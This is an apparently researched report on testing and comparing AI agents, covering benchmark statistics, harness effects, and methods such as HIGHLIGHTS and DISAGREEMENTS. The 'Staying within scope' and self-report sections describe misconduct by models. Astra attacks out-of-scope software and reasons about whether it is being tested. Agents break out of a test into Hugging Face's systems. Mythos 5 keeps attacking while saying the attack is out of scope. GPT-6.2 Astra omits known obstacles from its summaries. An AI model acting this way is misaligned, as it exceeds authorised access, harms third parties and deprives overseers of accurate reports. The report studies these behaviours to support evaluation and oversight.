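This formula treats every run as independent, but repeated runs of the same task are not. The τ-bench results rest on 26 tasks run five times each, or 130 ordinary runs per model. For an agent as consistent as C, though, the last four runs of each task give no information about how it would do on other tasks. An 80% score for such an agent on 26 tasks has a margin of error of about ±15 percentage points, however often the tester repeats them.

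Giving both agents the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, because only the tasks on which their results differ affect the comparison. If the better agent succeeds where the other fails on 3% of tasks, and the reverse happens on 1%, about 780 shared tasks are enough to detect the difference.

Even 780 runs is a lot when tasks are long. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how well OpenAI's models could break into a simulated company network. A typical successful run by GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, 1,500 runs would cost about $640,000. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that saves money by continuing tests where results are still uncertain and stopping where they are precise enough.

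Detecting rare violations takes even more runs. If an agent breaks a rule with probability $q$ on each run, its chance of completing $n$ runs without a violation is $(1-q)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives $q \approx 3/n$. After 300 clean runs, a designer still can't rule out a violation rate of about 1%, which would mean ten violations a day for an agent that does 1,000 tasks a day. Supporting a limit of one violation in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 clean runs. OpenAI ran a simulation for GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of Codex, its coding agent. If a type of violation never appeared in a test of that size, it could still happen about once in 18,000 tasks.

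Rejecting an agent takes far fewer test runs than clearing it. An agent that breaks a rule in 10% of runs has a 96% chance of breaking it at least once in the first 30. A designer with a small budget could reasonably use short tests to eliminate candidates first, and save the long tests for those that remain.

### Rankings that depend on the tasks

Running a benchmark more times doesn't correct errors in its tasks. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers in the answer key. Agents were markedly more accurate on the clean tasks than on the full set, and most were better calibrated. An agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong.

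The mix of tasks also matters, because agents fail in different ways. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested models on 150 customer-support tasks for a fictional computer-parts shop in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*. They work for Surge AI, the company that built the test environment. The best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the tasks. The models tested date from 2025, and stronger ones have since appeared.

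Weaker models made basic mistakes with tools. One needed to find customers in the gold loyalty tier but searched for a customer whose ID was "gold". Several mid-level models searched for the brand "Vortex Labs", got no results because the database spelled it "VortexLabs", and told the customer the shop didn't stock it. The strongest models mostly failed on common sense. A customer wrote that the name on her account "should be set to Sarah Kim", meaning the agent could find her under that name, but GPT-5 took this as a request to change the account.

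When agents fail in such different ways, their ranking can depend on the mix of tasks in the benchmark. In an invented example, agent A succeeds on 95% of simple lookups and 50% of tasks that need judgement, while agent B succeeds on 85% and 65%. If lookups make up 80% of the benchmark, A scores 86% and B scores 81%. If they make up 40%, A scores 68% and B scores 73%. Both sets of scores are correct, but the designer needs the one whose mix of tasks is closest to the real job or, better, separate results for each kind of task.

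### A score belongs to a configuration

Scores can also change a lot when the tasks and the model stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. An agent must work out the rules and the goal by playing. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two headline results for one model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference comes from the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model. These features preserve the model's internal reasoning between moves and compress long histories.

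| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort. The best adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. ARC Prize regards the Standard result as the fair comparison between companies, and the adapter result as a measure of how well a model does with its maker's own tools. A buyer who plans to use those tools may well care more about the adapter result.

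Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. Many news outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did this. Two months earlier, OpenAI had described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) how much Sol's score rose when it kept its reasoning and compressed its history.

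The scores don't measure how easy each configuration is to oversee. The adapter preserves hidden reasoning that ARC Prize couldn't read, while in the Standard harness, what the model carries forward is at least visible. A designer who chooses a configuration for its higher score could get one that is harder to inspect.

Safeguards can make as much difference to test results as a harness. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes biological-risk tests on variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that shared the same underlying model. With the external filters off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading safety screening. After learning of this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant, which refused every such request. Variants with full production safeguards refused throughout.

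Benchmark results depend on the test's set-up, which testers can get wrong. In AISI's simulated company network, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in every completed run, and Sol never did. But a misconfigured router had given the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, and the network had no human defenders. AISI has separately found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured capability.

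Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) conclude in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that evidence of reliability holds only for the exact configuration tested. When a developer changes the prompt, the model, a tool or a permission, someone has to retest whatever the change could affect. Testing is therefore a running cost for a frequently updated product, and before choosing an agent, the designer should ask who will pay for it.

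### Staying within scope

An agent can complete its task while doing something nobody authorised, and an ordinary success rate would still count that run as a success. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had tested sometimes took out-of-scope or prohibited actions to reach a goal in its cybersecurity tests. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 12.6% of those tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

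AISI then built a simulation to compare models on this point. It gave each model a security task with a limited scope and recorded whether the model attacked software outside that scope that other people relied on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. On 28 September, AISI summarised the finding as more frequent unsanctioned activity than in previous OpenAI models. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked out-of-scope software.

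AISI tested a pre-release version and switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so these rates are not forecasts for the product on sale. The sample may also have been small. The percentages would fit 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. If so, the gap between those two is too wide to be due to chance, but GPT-5.5's true rate could still be about 6%, the same as Sol's, even though it made no attacks in the test.

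AISI's own main worry is what it calls simulation awareness, where a model notices signs that its surroundings are fake and behaves differently. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that Astra often reasoned about whether it was in a simulation. It correctly spotted some flaws in the simulation and claimed others that did not exist. Within a single run, it might describe the same target as real at one point and simulated at another, and it frequently attacked while unsure. This could bias the results in either direction, since a model might attack more freely because it treats the target as fake, or hold back because it infers that someone is testing it.

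OpenAI's own test ranked the models in the opposite order. The test draws on a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI gives each model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that, without production safeguards, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%.

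| Test | What counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI cybersecurity tests, July 2026 | Attempting any out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach the goal | 12.6% | – |
| AISI simulation, September 2026 | Completing an attack on outside software | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI's scope test | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |

Both findings could be correct, since the tests measure different behaviour in different situations. OpenAI has an interest in the result, and a developer that knows about an incident can train against it as well as test for it. AISI is independent, but it also built its simulation around a known kind of failure, and it calls detecting new kinds an urgent open problem. Staying within scope is evidently not a single trait, and neither model is better at it in every situation. A designer who depends on an agent staying within scope would be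 wise to enforce that scope through permissions, whichever model does better on the test closest to the planned use.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly over concerns about whether it stayed within scope, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests. But the newer model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, as the blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This makes its similar scores less reassuring.

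### Agents' reports of their own failures

An overseer would need far fewer checks if an agent could reliably flag when it was likely to be wrong. The joint-value formula of Bansal and colleagues assumes that a system's stated confidence is accurate. Rabanser and colleagues tested this assumption by asking each agent to rate its confidence after it finished a task.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Anthropic's Claude models did particularly well. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it showed no clear gain and got worse in some of the newest models. A newer agent may therefore estimate its overall failure rate accurately but still be poor at identifying which tasks it failed. Discrimination is more useful than calibration to an overseer who has time to check only one result in five.

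These ratings are also of limited use because they come after the task. An overseer can use one to decide to review a report before sending it on, but not to stop a refund the agent has already paid. Preventing the refund would require the agent to express doubt before it acts, and these tests did not measure whether it can.

Asking an agent what it would do is even weaker evidence, because an agent that describes its rules correctly may still break them. After an incident in AISI's own tests in July 2026, researchers put Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, into simulated versions of the situation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work and asked it directly about attacking the target. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that as the number of edits grew, the model more often answered correctly that an attack was out of scope and would harm a real person,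 but it continued to attack just as often.

An agent's report on its finished work can mislead by omission. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it described what it had done. An overseer who relies on such a summary would miss some of the problems that most needed attention. Comparing a sample of each candidate's summaries with its logs would at least show how often this happens.

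### Tests with nobody in them

Almost all of these tests leave out the person who will work with the agent. The customers in τ-bench are simulated. ARC Prize brought in about 500 members of the public, but they played the games on their own to set a human baseline. Astra beat that baseline on 96% of levels by using fewer moves, and the test didn't require anyone to supervise it. While it played, Astra kept notes in a shorthand it had made up, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". The shorthand evidently worked well for the model, but the benchmark score doesn't depend on whether a person could follow the notes.

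Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who reviews its work, yet unacceptable if it works without review. Testing the agent alone can't show whether the reviewer would catch its failures.

In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated that as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In a real deployment, an overseer might have refused the request, and Astra's habit of asking would then have made it easier to stop than a model that never asks. But an overseer who had already approved forty requests that morning might have approved this one too. The 29.2% figure doesn't show which would happen.

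## Methods for showing people how agents behave differently

Designers can watch an agent at work to see what a test score leaves out, but watching random runs is inefficient. One crossing by the simulated crowd robot takes about 15 seconds. If two versions of the robot behave differently in one crossing out of 200, someone who watches 40 random crossings by each version has an 18% chance of seeing a situation where they differ. To have a 95% chance, they would need to watch about 600 crossings by each version, or two and a half hours of footage per version.

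Amir and Amir (2018) point out in *HIGHLIGHTS* that people shown long recordings also give up early or stop paying attention. They compare their alternative, a summary of the agent's behavior, to the videos that sports scouts use to judge players. Scouting videos tend to show only successes, but a summary of an agent should include its failures.

### Picking out one agent's important moments

HIGHLIGHTS is an algorithm that selects clips by how much the agent's choice matters. A driver who misses a motorway exit faces a long detour, while one who misses a turn in a city can often take the next. Amir and Amir measure the importance of a state as the gap between the agent's highest and lowest Q-values there:

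$$
I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)
$$

The software runs the agent in simulation and calculates $I(s)$ at every step. It keeps a short list of the most important states, and a new state replaces the lowest-scoring one if it scores higher. Each clip includes the states just before and after the important one, because a single moment of driving is hard to understand without context. For agents playing a version of Pac-Man, Amir and Amir took five clips of 40 states each from 50 games.

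Five clips chosen this way could all show nearly the same escape from the same ghost. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state only with the most similar state already on the list. A less important state can then stay on the list if no other state there resembles it.

Amir and Amir acknowledge that the gap makes less sense when an agent has many possible actions, because it would never consider the worst one. A later variant, which Amitai and Amir use in their experiments, measures the gap between the best action and the second best. This invented example shows the difference:

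| Situation | Q-values of three actions | Best minus worst | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | Stay in lane 10, change lane 9.8, steer into the barrier −50 | 60 | 0.2 |
| Motorway exit | Take it 10, drive on 4, brake hard 3 | 7 | 6 |

The original formula ranks the empty road far above the exit, and the variant corrects this. But the variant would also leave out a scene where a car can avoid a pedestrian by braking or swerving and hits them if it does neither, because that scene could have the same three numbers as the empty road.

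Both formulas depend on the agent's own estimates. An agent that fails to recognise a danger will give similar Q-values to every action, so the clip most relevant to safety may be left out. Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance ratings of several agents to reduce this problem.

Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, select moments by other criteria too:

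| Element | How the software finds it | What the clip can show |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent and infrequent situations | States with the highest and lowest visit counts | Typical behaviour, or situations the agent has little experience of |
| Certain and uncertain choices | States where the agent nearly always takes one action, or spreads its choices | What the agent has learned well, or where it may need help |
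| Minima and maxima | States whose value is no higher, or no lower, than that of any state that can follow | How the agent copes with trouble, or what it aims for |
| Sequences | The most likely path from a minimum to a valuable maximum | How the agent gets out of trouble |

They measure uncertainty by how evenly the agent spreads its choices. If it picks action $i$ with probability $p_i$ out of $N$ actions, then

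$$
\xi = \frac{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}{\ln N}
$$

The result is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and 1 if it takes every action equally often. An agent with four possible actions that splits evenly between two of them scores 0.5. The agent may be uncertain, or both actions may be equally good, so a person still has to watch the clip to find out which.

One of Sequeira and Gervasio's test agents shows why a single criterion isn't enough for choosing which clips to show people. They trained it to play Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a busy road and then a river, with a penalty of 10,000 points for drowning instead of the usual 200. In 2,000 test games it never drowned, but it lost 3,604 lives to traffic and 2,396 to the time limit, and it never got past the first level. Clips of the frog near water would make the agent look careful. Based on their trials with people, Sequeira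 and Gervasio warn that showing only good moments or only bad ones gives viewers false expectations.

A designer should also ask when the developers recorded the data. Records from training show what the agent found hard to learn, but they can include mistakes it no longer makes.

### Letting two agents branch from the same state

These methods summarise each agent separately, and the task itself often determines which moments are most important, such as when a ghost closes in or an exit comes up. Two good agents can therefore look identical. For example, two self-driving cars might brake equally well in emergencies, but one might follow other cars too closely the rest of the time. Following closely may never produce a gap in Q-values large enough for the summary to include a clip of it.

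Separate summaries can also mislead. Amitai and Amir trained one simulated car to keep its distance from other vehicles and another to drive fast in the right-hand lane. Every clip that HIGHLIGHTS chose for the first car happened to show it in the right-hand lane.

Their own algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, runs both agents together:

1. One agent, the Leader, acts in the simulation. At every state the software also asks the other agent, the Disagreer, what it would do.
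2. When the answers differ, the software saves the state and lets the Disagreer continue alone for a few steps (five in Frogger, ten on the motorway).
3. The software restores the saved state, and the Leader carries on to the next disagreement.
4. After ten simulations, the agents swap roles and the process starts again. The swap matters because the Leader determines which situations come up.
5. The software ranks the disagreements, removes near-duplicates and shows the top five, with both agents on screen at once.

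The ranking has to compare Q-values that may be on different scales. Amitai and Amir therefore rescale each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1:

$$
Q' = \frac{Q - \min Q}{\max Q - \min Q}
$$

An agent's value for a state is its highest $Q'$ there, and the joint value $V(s)$ is the sum of both agents' values. The importance of a disagreement is the difference in joint value between the last states that the two agents reach:

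$$
\text{Im} = \left| V(s_{\text{last}}^{\text{Leader}}) - V(s_{\text{last}}^{\text{Disagreer}}) \right|
$$

They look at the last states because many disagreements between agents make no lasting difference. For example, one car may overtake on the left and the other on the right, but a few seconds later both are in the same place.

Suppose one agent's Q-values run from −20 to 80 and the other's from 0 to 5. The first agent rates the Leader's last state at 60 and the second rates it at 4. Both ratings become 0.8 after rescaling, for a joint value of 1.6. They rate the Disagreer's last state at 10 and 2, which become 0.3 and 0.4, for a joint value of 0.7. The disagreement's score is the difference between the joint values, 0.9 out of a maximum of 2.

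Suppose each agent rates its own last state at 0.9 and the other's at 0.3. Both states have a joint value of 1.2, so the disagreement scores zero and ranks at the bottom of the list. The formula favours cases where both agents rate the same last state as worse. That helps a designer find the weaker agent, but it can hide a conflict of priorities, such as one between a fast car and a cautious car that each rate their own result higher.

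Rescaling has a weakness too. If an agent's Q-values run from −10,000 to 5,000 because its developers set one very large penalty, rescaling shrinks a difference of 150 points to 0.01. That agent's ratings will hardly affect the ranking, except near the disaster the penalty was meant to prevent.

### Separating priorities from ability

*Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Gajcin and colleagues, looks for the conflicts of priority that this ranking can bury. It collects disagreements in the same way, with ten steps for each agent after the split, then keeps only those that pass three tests:

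$$
\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\max \text{softmax}(Q_A) + \max \text{softmax}(Q_B)\right] > 0.8
$$

$$
|V_A(s) - V_B(s)| < 0.1, \qquad |V_A(o_A) - V_B(o_B)| < 0.1
$$

Softmax turns an agent's Q-values into shares that add up to 1, with the largest share going to the action with the highest Q-value. The first test therefore requires both agents to be confident, at least on average. The second requires them to give the starting state $s$ about the same value. The third, which is meant to screen out differences in ability, requires the value each agent gives to the state it reaches, $o_A$ or $o_B$, to be about the same for both agents.

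Gajcin and colleagues tried this on a simulated car merging into a lane where another car was driving. A safety-first policy slowed down and merged behind. They trained further policies with different weights on making progress and compared each with the safety-first one over 1,000 runs:

| Weight on progress | All disagreements | Disagreements of priority | Where the car merged |
|---|---|---|---|
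| 1 | 1,490 | 0 | Behind |
| 2 | 2,779 | 182 | In front |
| 3 | 2,464 | 216 | In front |
| 4 | 2,756 | 927 | In front |

The filter found no disagreements over priorities between policies trained on the same reward, or between a competent policy and a barely trained one. Yet two competent policies trained on the same reward for the same length of time disagreed roughly two or three times per run. Most disagreements are evidently of little help in choosing an agent.

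The confidence test looks fragile. The car has five actions, and if the four rejected ones have equal Q-values, the best action passes 0.8 once its Q-value is about 2.8 points higher. That margin is tiny in a task where the penalty for a crash is 1,000. Multiplying every reward by ten would leave the best policy unchanged but make it look far more confident. The other two tests rely on the agents' own value estimates, so a bad driver that overestimates the value of its position could pass as one with different preferences. The barely trained policies in this experiment didn't pass, but they hadn't learned any meaningful strategy.

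The final explanation is a sentence stating, for example, that one policy prefers states with a lower speed and a larger steering angle than the other does. A developer could use that, but a car buyer would probably learn more from a clip of one car pulling in ahead of another.

### Searching for a scenario that separates the agents

DISAGREEMENTS finds only situations that come up in its simulations. It also assumes discrete actions, such as "change lane". The crowd robot chooses a velocity, and two versions will almost never choose exactly the same one, so nearly every state would count as a disagreement. A developer could ignore differences below some threshold, but Du and colleagues object that they would have to tune it by hand for each task and that the choice could greatly affect the clips.

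One method searches for informative scenarios, in which two robots behave differently. A simulator runs two copies of the same scene, one for each robot. At each step, a search program picks an *environment action*, which changes something other than the robots, and applies it to both copies. Each robot then responds according to its own policy. The program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences of actions and returns more often to those that have made the robots behave differently.

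Du and colleagues measure difference in two ways. *Action divergence* compares the robots' choices at one step, and *state divergence* compares where they end up:

$$
d_a = \sum_i \left(\pi^{(1)}_i - \pi^{(2)}_i\right)^2, \qquad d_s = \sum_i \left(s^{(1)}_i - s^{(2)}_i\right)^2
$$

Here $\pi^{(1)}_i$ is the $i$-th number in the first robot's action and $s^{(1)}_i$ is the $i$-th number in its final state. The search receives a reward of $d_a$ at every step and $\alpha d_s$ at the end if either robot reaches its goal, where the developer sets the weight $\alpha$. If neither robot reaches its goal in time, the final reward comes from an optional rule of thumb.

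Action divergence can mislead by itself, because two robots can keep making opposite choices that cancel out. In this invented example, both robots start from the same place, each step lasts one second, and only their sideways movement differs:

| Scenario | Total $d_a$ over four steps | Final distance apart | $d_s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zigzag: the robots move in opposite directions at 1 m/s and reverse at every step | 4 × 2² = 16 | 0 m | 0 |
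| Drift: one goes straight and the other drifts left at 0.5 m/s | 4 × 0.5² = 1 | 2 m | 4 |

A search that used action divergence alone would select the zigzag, although a viewer would see two robots wobble and finish side by side. When the search also includes state divergence, the zigzag scores 16 and the drift scores $1 + 4\alpha$, so the search selects the drift once $\alpha$ is above 3.75. The developer also has to decide how to scale the numbers in the state. If the state includes a position in metres and a heading in degrees, a small turn can count for more than a wide detour.

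Two robots can diverge a great deal without either being dangerous, for example by passing safely on opposite sides of a crowd. Du and colleagues built their method on adaptive stress testing, which searches for scenarios that make an agent fail. They describe an earlier comparative version that searches for scenarios where one agent fails and the other doesn't. That version seems closer to what a designer concerned with safety needs, although it would miss differences that never end in failure, such as hesitation.

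Each search covers one pair of agents, so comparing $N$ agents takes $N(N-1)/2$ searches per starting layout, or 45 for ten agents and 190 for twenty. Du and colleagues used two layouts for each of three pairs, so they ran six searches and produced six clips. Ten agents would need 90 searches with two layouts per pair. The researchers hope to include all the agents in one search in future.

A simpler method works when the candidate agents share a scoring rule. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) wanted to show people whether an update had improved an agent that collects coloured balls on a grid and avoids lava. Their software shows the old and new versions side by side on the layout where the two versions' scores differ most. This method doesn't require Q-values or comparisons of individual actions.

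Showing people only the layout where two versions of an agent differ most can mislead them about which version is better overall. Suppose that after an update, an agent scores 5 points higher on one layout and 1 point lower on each of 17 others. People would see the 5-point gain, although the agent's total score fell by 12 points.

### What the methods need and what they distort

| Method | What it needs | Actions it can handle |
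|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS | The agent's Q-values and simulated runs | Discrete |
| Interestingness elements | Visit counts and value estimates | Discrete, as tested |
| DISAGREEMENTS | Both agents' Q-values and a simulator that can return to a saved state | Discrete |
| Preference filter of Gajcin and colleagues | The same, plus three thresholds and meaningful state features | Discrete |
| Adaptive search | Both policies and a simulator whose surroundings the search can control | Continuous |
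| Score contrast of Solomon and colleagues | A shared score and a set of test layouts | Any |

Only adaptive search and score contrast would work on the crowd robot, because it has no Q-values and chooses continuous velocities. Few manufacturers are likely to share Q-values with a buyer comparing rival products, or to let the buyer run their policy in an outside simulator, so most of these methods are tools for developers choosing between versions of their own agent.

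A simulator also limits what the clips can show about people. Adaptive search gives both robots the same scenario, which is easy when simulated pedestrians ignore the robot, as they do in Liu and colleagues' work. If the pedestrians reacted, the two crowds would start to differ as soon as the robots behaved differently, and the search would no longer be comparing the robots in the same crowd.

The most serious distortion is that a clip chosen for contrast looks the same whether the difference arises in one run out of two or one out of 10,000. Amir and Amir noticed that people sometimes based their choice of agent on a single event, and recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is. This should be fairly easy with DISAGREEMENTS, because the software finds each situation during normal runs and can count how often similar ones occur.

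Adaptive search makes it harder to estimate how often a difference occurs, because the program steers towards unusual scenarios. Du and colleagues start from a general stress-testing reward that includes a term for the environment's own actions, which a developer could use to penalise unlikely events, but their reward for contrast has no such term. A designer could use the search to find a difference and then run ordinary simulations to estimate how often it happens.

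Contrasting agents can also make one look worse at something it does well. Amitai and Amir trained a car to drive fast while keeping a large gap to the vehicle in front. In the clips that DISAGREEMENTS selected, the car's lane happened to be empty, so it drove faster than the other agent and seemed to give distance less priority.

The comparative methods don't show failures that both agents share. If two robots both treat a person in a wheelchair as furniture, they'll take similar paths, and a search for differences will miss the problem. A designer who relies only on comparison could pick the better of two unsafe robots without learning that neither was fit to deploy.

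### Comparing language-model agents from their transcripts

Most of this work concerns games and robots, where a clip shows what happened. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concluded that clip-based summaries don't suit agents without visual input, such as personal assistants. Language-model agents don't normally supply Q-values either. A designer usually has only a transcript of messages, tool calls and results.

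In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) summarise how teams of robots behave using only records of which robot completed which task, and in what order. Their software draws a diagram with an arrow from one task to another if the first is always completed before the second. If a run doesn't establish the order, the diagram branches, and the written explanations say that a task "may" need to come first. Different runs can produce different diagrams, so the researchers suggest showing a representative one, such as the most frequent. People who see only that diagram would miss a rare run in which one robot entered a building before another had put out the fire.

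*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turns transcripts of language-model agents into behavioural profiles. Three researchers and three language models read 408 transcripts and proposed ways in which agents differ, and the team reduced these to 23 axes. One axis records whether an agent asks the user questions before its first answer, after it, both or never. The team then ran 18 models three times on each of 86 everyday tasks, with a language model playing the user. Another model labelled each transcript on every axis without knowing which agent had produced it. When at least two of three human annotators agreed on a label, the model's label matched theirs in 83.5% of cases.

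Several of the differences matter to anyone who has to check an agent's work. Most GPT and Claude models state their assumptions, while Qwen and Google's models more often leave them out. If a travel plan doesn't mention that it assumes the user has a car, a user without one could book a hotel before finding out. When a user's requirements conflict, Qwen models, and especially Google's, more often change or break one without making that clear.

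Song and colleagues calculate how similar two models are from their label frequencies. If models A and B receive label $l$ on axis $j$ with frequencies $p_{jl}$ and $q_{jl}$, then

$$
\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{1}{23}\sum_{j=1}^{23} \frac{1}{2}\sum_{l} |p_{jl} - q_{jl}|
$$

Two models that matched on 22 axes but never behaved alike on the remaining one would score about 0.96 overall, which is higher than the average of 0.93 within the GPT-5.6 family. Designers should therefore ignore the overall score and look at the axes that affect oversight, such as unstated assumptions.

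Models don't describe their own behaviour accurately enough to replace reading transcripts. When Song and colleagues had 14 models describe their typical behaviour in a questionnaire, the answers matched the most common observed behaviour on 51% of axes, compared with 33% for random answers. Designers also can't rely on a prompt to change habits they dislike in a candidate. When two Gemma models were told to adopt their rarest behaviour on each axis, they did so in about 22% of cases on average, up from about 3%. They readily added decorative symbols, but the smaller model didn't change how it handled missing information at all.

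An agent's habits depend on its configuration as well as its model. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) draws on 345,667 transcripts from 21 benchmarks and finds stable, model-specific patterns even after accounting for the task and the harness (the software around the model). *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) finds that the harness and the reasoning effort also affect behaviour. It warns against treating behavioural profiles as evidence of a model's reasoning, since they cover only tool calls and their effects.

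Simple counts from transcripts are easy to misread. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) compares 126 combinations of model and software on coding tasks. Two agents can have the same high error rate even though one recovers quickly and the other keeps making errors. Designers can tell them apart if they also see how often each agent recovers and how long its runs of errors last. An overseer could leave the first agent alone but would need to stop the second early.

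Being able to tell agents apart doesn't prove that their differences matter for safety. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) reports that a classifier identified which of ten coding agents had produced a new transcript 85.7% of the time, but it could have done so from habits that don't affect safety.

### Which ideas carry over

The search for disagreement transfers to language models, at least for single replies. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 410,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a manager wants a paragraph promising the board that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models answered each request, and another model scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value. The disagreement on a request $x$ is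 the larger of the two standard deviations:

$$
D(x) = \max\left(\text{SD of scores for value 1},\ \text{SD of scores for value 2}\right)
$$

The researchers kept requests with $D \ge 1.5$, which for two models means scores at least 3 points apart on one of the values. They also removed near-duplicates, giving priority to requests with more disagreement. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and DISAGREEMENTS are similarly designed to avoid showing the same scene twice.

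Strong disagreement between models can point to requests they handle badly. Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published rules for their behaviour. All five failed on 1.1% of random requests and on 5.1% of requests where they disagreed strongly. The judges were language models, which agreed with one another only moderately. All five models also failed on 0.7% of requests with little disagreement, so looking for disagreement still misses some failures that the models share.

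Agents are harder to compare on longer tasks. Two language-model agents almost never write the same text, so exact comparison fails, as it does for the crowd robot's velocities. Someone first has to sort the agents' actions into categories. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) provides a set of categories, along with software that supports each label with a quotation from the transcript so that a designer can check it.

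Branching would need a copy of the agent's files and accounts at the moment of the split. The second agent would also have to continue from a history that the first one wrote, which might make it act differently than it would in its own run. Starting both agents on the same task in identical sandboxes avoids this, although they may soon face different situations. Instead of using Q-values, the designer could rank the results by each agent's effects, such as failed tests, deleted files or money spent.

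Comparing agents' behavior also requires repeated runs. In tests by Song and colleagues, the labels for two runs of the same model matched only 11 percentage points more often than those for runs of two different models on the same task. A designer who reads one transcript from each candidate could easily mistake chance variation for a difference between the agents.

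## Experiments in which people pick the better agent

Researchers have mostly tested these methods with the same basic experiment. They train several agents whose ranking they know, show people how the agents behave but not their scores, and count how often people pick the better one. This measures how well people can judge an agent by watching it, which a designer has to do when no score covers everything that matters.

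### Chosen clips against random ones

Amir and Amir recruited 40 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online jobs. Each person looked at summaries of two Pac-Man agents at a time and chose which one should play on their behalf, earning a 10-cent bonus for a correct choice. The three agents in the study had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average, respectively. Everyone judged all three pairs of agents with three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS clips, random clips, and the first clips from a recording. The first clips represent what people would see if they watched until they ran out of time.

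People chose best with HIGHLIGHTS. Their odds of choosing correctly (right answers per wrong answer) were 2.4 times as high as with random clips. If people chose correctly 60% of the time with random clips, for example, they would do so 78% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. The odds were 12 times as high as with the first clips, which misled people about the easiest pair of agents, probably because the best agent took more risks early in the game. One person objected that it "made some risky turns which will end his play".

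The advantage over random clips was statistically clear for only one of the three pairs. In a second experiment with 48 people, it was clear for all three. This experiment also tested HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the version that avoids near-duplicate clips. For the closest pair, the odds of a right choice were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with the basic version. Both experiments used the same game and agents, so the second is a useful repeat but doesn't show that the result holds for other tasks.

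Du and colleagues found a larger effect with their crowd robots. Forty people watched pairs of robots heading for the same goal and picked the better one. They then watched one clip of each pair and ranked all three robots. Some clips came from the search for scenarios where two robots behave differently, and the rest showed random scenarios.

| Task | Searched clips | Random clips | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
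| Pick the better of two robots | 114 of 120 (95%) | 65 of 120 (54%) | 50% |
| Put three robots in the right order | 26 of 40 (65%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 17% |

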